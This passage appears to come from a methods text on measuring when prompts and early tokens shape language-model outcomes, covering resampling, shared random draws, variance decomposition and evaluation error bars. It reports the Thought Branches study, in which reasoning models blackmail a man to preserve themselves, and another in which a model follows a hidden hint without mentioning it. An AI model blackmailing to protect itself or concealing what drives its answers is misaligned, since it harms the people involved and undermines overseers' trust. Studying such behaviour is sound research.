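A crossed design can show that a prompt changes the outcome, but not when in the run it does so. To find out, researchers cut a run at several points and generate many continuations from each, as they do to find forking tokens. A change in the distribution of outcomes between two cuts must come from the text between them. This method measures the combined effect of that text, but it doesn't show which word mattered, or whether the effect was direct or came through the words that followed.

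Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used this method to test whether the reasons a model writes down affect what it does. In their scenario, a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 texts that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Removing lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while removing sentences that planned the threat had a larger effect.

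A model often writes a removed idea again a few sentences later, which hides the effect of removing it. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer came back, which took only about one to four attempts for statements about survival. Their final measure uses only texts in which the idea never returns. Those texts may differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is less clean. A model could also act to protect itself without writing that down, and deleting sentences cannot test for this.

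### Replacing one early event

Researchers isolate the direct influence of an early event by replacing it and keeping the later text the same, as in the experiment that changed "Okay" to "First". To measure the total effect, they must have the model regenerate everything after the replacement.

Keeping the later text also creates combinations that the model would rarely write, and models may react to the mismatch. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or copied from another text had effects near zero on average. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. However, a generated sentence may also contain other ideas that fit the context, so the larger effect need not come from the doubt or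 ethical concern alone.

Experimenters can also keep the text and change the prompt. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as that a professor preferred answer B. They chose 40 reasoning texts that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the text, and generated 100 continuations. The more of the text they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, so a hint could still influence the answer through the text after it was removed from the prompt.

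Macar and colleagues infer that the hint's influence builds up gradually over the text. But the texts they chose all ended in the hinted answer, and keeping more of any text makes its original answer more likely on average. Texts that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a fair comparison.

### Sharing random draws between conditions

Two conditions can also use the same random numbers. If X and Y are the outcomes of a pair of runs, one from each condition, then

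Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

When sharing random numbers makes two runs tend to succeed or fail together, their outcomes have positive covariance, so the difference between them is less noisy but has the same average.

Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" in one token, with a 50 per cent chance of "yes" under one prompt and a 70 per cent chance under another. If the random draws are shared ideally, every draw that gives "yes" under the first prompt also gives "yes" under the second. The answers then differ in only 20 per cent of pairs, always with "no" under the first prompt and "yes" under the second. About 37 pairs would be enough for the comparison that needed 93 separate runs per condition.

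Even with the same seed, a change of prompt can replace the chosen token with one whose probability rose less. This can happen when the program lays the probabilities end to end and picks the token whose interval contains the random draw. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, and a draw of 0.32 picks the second. If another prompt changes the probabilities to 0.33, 0.60 and 0.07, the same draw picks the first token, although the second token's probability rose far more. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) avoids such switches by adding a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and choosing the token with the highest total.

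Shared draws have been used to compare models, but the formula applies equally to comparing two prompts. On computer science questions with one-letter answers, sharing draws reduced the number of samples needed to compare two small Llama models by 40 per cent. The saving reached 75 per cent for more similar models and disappeared for very different ones.

Sharing random numbers between runs probably helps less when the runs are long and path-dependent. After two runs diverge, the same random number applies to different prefixes, so one early split can make their endings practically independent. However, Corvelo Benz and colleagues report savings on school maths and programming, where answers are longer than one letter.

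The pair is the unit of replication in this design, so one shared seed provides only one replicate. Fixing the seed reduces noise in a particular comparison but cannot show whether another seed would give the same result. Sharing draws also changes how often one condition beats the other. In the yes-or-no example with separate draws, 35 per cent of pairs would have a "yes" only under the second prompt, and 15 per cent only under the first. With ideal sharing, these figures are 20 per cent and zero. The average difference is 20 points either way, but sharing draws can change win-based rankings of three or more models.

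### Measuring how settled a run is

For any outcome that either happens or does not, p is its chance given only the prompt, and V is its chance once the opening is also fixed. The outcome's variance is p(1 − p), and the share settled by the opening is Var(V)/(p(1 − p)). By the law of total variance, the variance still open is the average of V(1 − V). When the outcome is a correct answer, the settled share equals the gap in accuracy between new continuations of openings from runs that ended right and new continuations of openings from runs that ended wrong.

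Suppose a story starts out equally likely to end happily or sadly. After 50 tokens, the chance of a happy ending, V, is 90 per cent in half the runs and 10 per cent in the other half. Each value of V is 0.4 away from the average, so Var(V) is 0.16. The total variance of the ending is 0.25, so the first 50 tokens account for 64 per cent of it.

The settled share also equals the correlation between the outcomes of two independent continuations of the same opening, which gives a simple way to estimate it. The researcher generates many openings from one prompt, continues each one twice, and counts how often the two endings match:

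settled share = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the story example, the endings would match 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, which again gives 0.64. With 100 openings, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.49 to 0.79.

More continuations per opening do not make up for having few openings. Estimating V for each opening and taking the variance of those estimates also creates a bias. With ten continuations per opening, the estimates vary by chance even if the openings have settled nothing, so the share averages about 10 per cent instead of zero.

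The settled share never falls as the opening gets longer, and it reaches 1 when the text contains the whole outcome. Evidence of path dependence therefore comes from how early the share rises, not from a high value near the end. The openings must also come from a random sample of runs, because selecting runs by whether they succeeded changes the distribution of V. If the researcher pools several prompts, differences between them settle part of the variance before the first token, and the calculation has to separate that part from the effect of sampling.

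### Guidance on error bars and repeated runs

Published guidance on testing models uses the same law, usually with questions in place of openings. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a score into differences between questions and differences between answers to the same question. Repeated runs reduce only the variation between answers. *GYROval* quotes earlier advice to average the answers to each question before computing the standard error, because several answers to one question are not independent. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, a correct standard error can be more than three times the one researchers usually report.

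Studies differ on how much repeated runs help. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that they could shorten the confidence intervals of programming scores by at most 23 per cent, and by 14 per cent for the median model. It recommends a pilot of two or three runs. Wang found that repetition can help a lot when comparing two models on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for similar models, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out and most of the remaining noise comes from sampling.

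Wang estimates that on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models that are run once each, without pairing their answers by question, must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the answers and averaging over runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. Experiments on path dependence usually compare conditions on the same prompts, so they can benefit in the same way.

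In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a statistical guide, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to its announcement, NIST's *New Report*, evaluators should state whether a score describes the questions in the test or the wider population of similar questions. A score for the population needs a wider interval, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. The same distinction applies in an experiment on prompts, where a result can describe either the wordings tested or the wider population of similar wordings.

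The guide also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but their answers to the same question varied less between runs on the table problems. NIST also drafted a separate guide to running benchmark tests, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

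Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small tests such as AIME, and found that some published gains disappeared under stricter conditions. The paper on Open-RS, a set of three small reasoning models, had reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent from reinforcement learning on several maths tests. Over ten seeds on AIME 2024, the models averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 per cent, compared with 28.7 for the model they started from, and none of these gains was statistically significant. DeepScaleR, another model trained with reinforcement learning, kept a clear lead at 37.0 per cent.

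With the spread between seeds that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, one run of the first Open-RS model would beat one run of the original model by 10 points or more about one time in ten, so single runs could have suggested a large gain. But they list the original Open-RS scores as based on 32 generations per problem, so too few seeds cannot be the whole explanation. They also standardised the hardware, software, prompts and settings, and any of these changes could have contributed.

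Changing the prompt or model can also overturn conclusions. Messing cites Baumann and colleagues, who re-evaluated studies that used language models to label data. When the model and prompt varied, 31 per cent of the hypotheses led to a wrong conclusion with strong models. Someone who deliberately searched for a suitable model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68 per cent of the statistically significant effects.
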